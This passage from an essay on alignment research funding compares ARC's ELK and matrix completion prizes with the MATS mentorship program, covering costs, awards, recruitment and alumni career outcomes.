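Some of the difference had causes other than the contests' design. The 197 proposals came from perhaps 160 people, and far more people were interested in alignment in 2022 than in 2017. The fairest comparison is also with the first round of the earlier prize, when it too was new. ELK attracted about four times as many people as that round, and a second ELK contest might have shrunk as quickly as the earlier prize did. The contests differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered most.

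### The matrix completion prizes

ARC's next contest also had a precisely defined problem but attracted much less attention. In May 2023, *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for answering either of two mathematical questions. An answer could be a fast algorithm or a proof, under an accepted assumption, that none exists.

Both questions concern square grids of numbers with some entries missing. The completed grid *B* has to be positive semidefinite, which means that *v*ᵀ*Bv* is at least zero for every list of numbers *v*. Tables of correlations always have this property. Suppose that height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, as do weight and waist size, but the correlation between height and waist size is missing. The missing number has to be at least 0.62, because two quantities that both follow weight so closely can't be only loosely related to each other.

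The first question was how quickly a computer, given *m* entries of an *n* × *n* grid, can tell whether any valid completion exists. In the second, the computer is given a grid *A* and must find a valid completion of *m* entries of *AA*ᵀ. Computing each entry of *AA*ᵀ takes about *n* multiplications, so computing *m* of them takes about *nm*. ARC wanted finding the completion to take little longer than computing those *m* entries. With *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 10,000, computing the entries takes about 10 million multiplications, whereas computing all of *AA*ᵀ in the ordinary way takes about a billion.

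ARC cared about these questions because it was trying to estimate quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output without running the network many times. The questions were close to one of the simplest cases for which ARC had no fast method.

Nobody fully solved either problem. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* mentions "a number of submissions" that were useful and awards three partial prizes of $500. One went to Elad Hazan, who had solved a related problem and pointed ARC to the paper, one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos, who had posted an analysis in a comment, and one to Shalev Ben-David, who had shown how one problem could be converted into another. Before the contest closed, ARC came to suspect that its first question had no solution as fast as it wanted, and advised people not to start.

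The difficulty was how the running time grew with precision. ARC would tolerate a small error, ε, but hoped the running time would depend only on the logarithm of the precision, so that tightening the error from a thousandth to a millionth would only double that part of the running time. With polynomial dependence, the same change could multiply it by a thousand or more. ARC guessed that polynomial dependence was possible but challenging. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions with polynomial dependence in January 2024, after the contest had ended.

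The contest, which paid $1,500 in awards, helped change ARC's research goals. ARC had wanted an estimator whose estimates of *v*ᵀ*AA*ᵀ*v*, which can't be negative, would also be non-negative for every *v*. It now expected this to be too hard to compute and settled for a weaker condition, that the estimate be non-negative for a particular *v* once the estimator has a proof for that *v*. A separate proof by Neyman also supported the change, so the submissions were only part of the reason for it. Still, ARC described this specific change publicly, and no one can point to a comparable result from the ELK entries.

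There is no sign that ARC recruited anyone through the matrix prizes. ARC didn't mention hiring in the results, and neither Angell nor any of the four recipients is among its current full-time researchers. Someone could solve a matrix problem without knowing or caring what it had to do with AI, whereas an ELK entrant had to spend hours studying ARC's view of alignment.

ARC launched another contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in June 2026. LessWrong's page *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists no ARC prizes between 2023 and early 2026, though the list may be incomplete. ARC can presumably score entries to the new challenge by measuring their errors, so it shouldn't need the judgment calls that complicated the ELK prize.

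### When prizes work

In early fall 2022, the research organization Rethink Priorities investigated whether to offer an alignment prize of tens of millions of dollars or more, and later posted the investigation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author spent about 16 hours on it and warned that it probably contained mistakes. The author mildly favored such a prize, but only if the organizers could find the right question and run the contest especially well.

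According to the investigation, successful prizes for inventions have often been for engineering problems where everyone can recognize a solution. Its main example is the British government's rewards for finding longitude at sea. It therefore predicts that prizes will suit experimental work better than alignment theory, and advises against a very large prize for theory. It adds that contestants need to know what would win, and that "these five alignment researchers liked it" gives them little to work toward. It credits that point to Mark Xu, who had judged the ELK prize with Christiano a few months earlier.

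By these standards ELK was a poor choice for a prize, because ARC could test a solution only by trying to think of a counterexample. But the advice assumes that the organizer wants to buy an answer. An employer judging candidates needs to see their reasoning more than a correct answer, and will have to rely on its own opinion of that reasoning anyway.

Rethink Priorities also compared prizes with very large salaries for researchers. A salary buys something close to full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of someone's spare time. A colleague of the author added that a contest would be worthwhile only if it attracted mostly people from outside alignment, since otherwise it would just move existing researchers between problems. The colleague doubted that money would attract them, because established computer scientists may already earn well.

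The ELK prize looks cheap next to the investigation's forecast for a reasonably successful $100 million prize, which was about $570 per hour of research. ARC's awards came to perhaps $86 an hour, and would have reached $570 only if the average entrant had spent three hours. The ELK hours weren't as useful as the forecast's research hours, however, because entrants spent many of them learning the problem.

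### Training with a mentor

MATS, the program that Sam Marks joined after winning his ELK prize, recruits people for alignment research in almost the opposite way. It selects applicants before they do the work, pays everyone it accepts, and gives each of them a mentor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran MATS at first, starting with a trial in the winter of 2021–22 that had one mentor, Evan Hubinger.

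SERI (2022) invited applications for a summer program with four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week research sprint to test whether mentor and scholar suited each other, and eight weeks in Berkeley. Scholars who completed all three stages would receive $22,000, slightly more than the largest first-round ELK prize, plus expenses.

SERI believed that many potential researchers had the talent but lacked contacts, peers, savings or a tolerance for risk. A contest helps with only some of these. ELK entrants in Berkeley found peers, and anyone could get a reply from ARC, but entrants who couldn't afford to work unpaid had to risk not winning. SERI was also much more selective. Its main constraint was mentors' time, so it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than accept a weak one. ARC could let anyone enter because a weak proposal took up little more than the time needed to read it.

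There is no sign that early MATS cohorts used ELK as an entrance test or recruited its entrants as a group. SERI's invitation doesn't mention the contest, and applicants had to answer questions written by each mentor. But the timing suited ELK entrants, since applications closed in late May, about ten weeks after ARC announced its final results. Xu and Barnes were both mentors that summer. Both routes could also lead to ARC. One early MATS alumnus, asked whether the program had done any harm, said they would otherwise have practiced more coding but that this "wouldn't be useful for ARC", so they had probably gone on to work there or hoped to.

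The table compares the ELK prize with MATS's most recent figures.

| | ELK prize | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Anyone who sent a proposal | About 120 of 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 |
| Time | Often 20 to 30 hours, by the few available accounts | 12 weeks |
| Pay | $1,000 to $20,000 for award-winners, nothing for others | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Feedback | Comments by email and a published reply to each main type of proposal | A mentor and a research manager throughout |
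| Organizer's cost | About $1,400 in awards per proposal | About $35,000 per person in 2025 |
| Later work in AI safety | At least 8 of 32 awardees | 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 |

The cost of MATS has probably risen. For the program that starts in January 2027, MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing, or about $44,000 over 12 weeks, on top of a stipend of about $18,000. ELK entrants needed no computing budget, but they also couldn't learn to run experiments by entering.

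MATS's career figures look far better than those for the ELK winners, partly because MATS has followed its alumni and ARC hasn't published anything similar. The evidence was weaker for the first four MATS programs. In a 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 alumni, or 46 percent, and 78 percent of them were working on alignment in a job or independently. If none of the people who didn't answer were doing so, the share would fall to

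0.46 × 0.78 ≈ 36 percent.

The corresponding minimum for ELK is 31 percent, if Mills's paper and Skade's funded study count. This is close to the MATS minimum, but the ELK figure covers only the winners, while the MATS figure covers everyone who finished. MATS has since reported the 80 percent in the table, so the low estimate for its early cohorts looks too pessimistic.

In the 2024 survey, 82 percent of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or added a significant portion of its value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship. Thirty percent said they would have come without a stipend. In a later survey, MATS asked 123 alumni how the program had helped them. They most often chose better skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). People who had done well were more likely to respond, but the answers still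 help show which of the program's benefits a contest could provide. An ELK prize could strengthen a résumé and introduce someone to Christiano and Xu, but it could hardly provide a reference based on months of work together.

### What the money could have bought

ARC's $274,000 in awards would have paid one of its researchers for 8 to 22 months, depending on where the salary fell in the advertised range. Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of an additional scholar at $35,000 in 2025, and at that rate the same money would have trained about eight people. If 80 percent of them stayed in the field, that would be about six researchers, at roughly $44,000 each.

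The ELK awards cost about $34,000 for each of the eight winners known to have held research jobs or doctoral places in AI safety. That seems cheaper, but at least three of the eight had worked on AI before. The cost is about $91,000 for each of the three documented newcomers, and the real figure depends on the careers of winners and losing entrants whom nobody has traced. MATS has the same problem to a lesser degree. It accepts about one applicant in 18, and some of the people it chooses would have become alignment researchers without it.

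Staff time adds to the contest's cost. If Christiano and Xu spent a combined two hours on each proposal, including correspondence and the final write-up, the total would be 394 hours. That is about ten weeks of full-time work, worth about $54,000 at a salary in the middle of ARC's range. Including this time and the retreat for winners would raise the cost per proposal from $1,400 to about $2,000. The lost research may have mattered more than the money, because Christiano and Xu were ARC's only researchers when the contest opened. MATS's $35,000 is probably incomplete too, since it was the cost of adding one more scholar and may not cover the time of mentors whose employers pay them.

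Neither organization's accounts include the time that entrants spent on the contest. MATS pays people while they learn, but roughly 100 ELK entrants received nothing. At 20 hours each, they gave about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Some enjoyed it or learned from it, and ARC had never promised to pay them, but the contest looks cheap partly because their work was unpaid.

The comparison with a salary also holds only if ARC had someone to pay. Until it filled its vacancies, it couldn't spend the prize money on a year of research.
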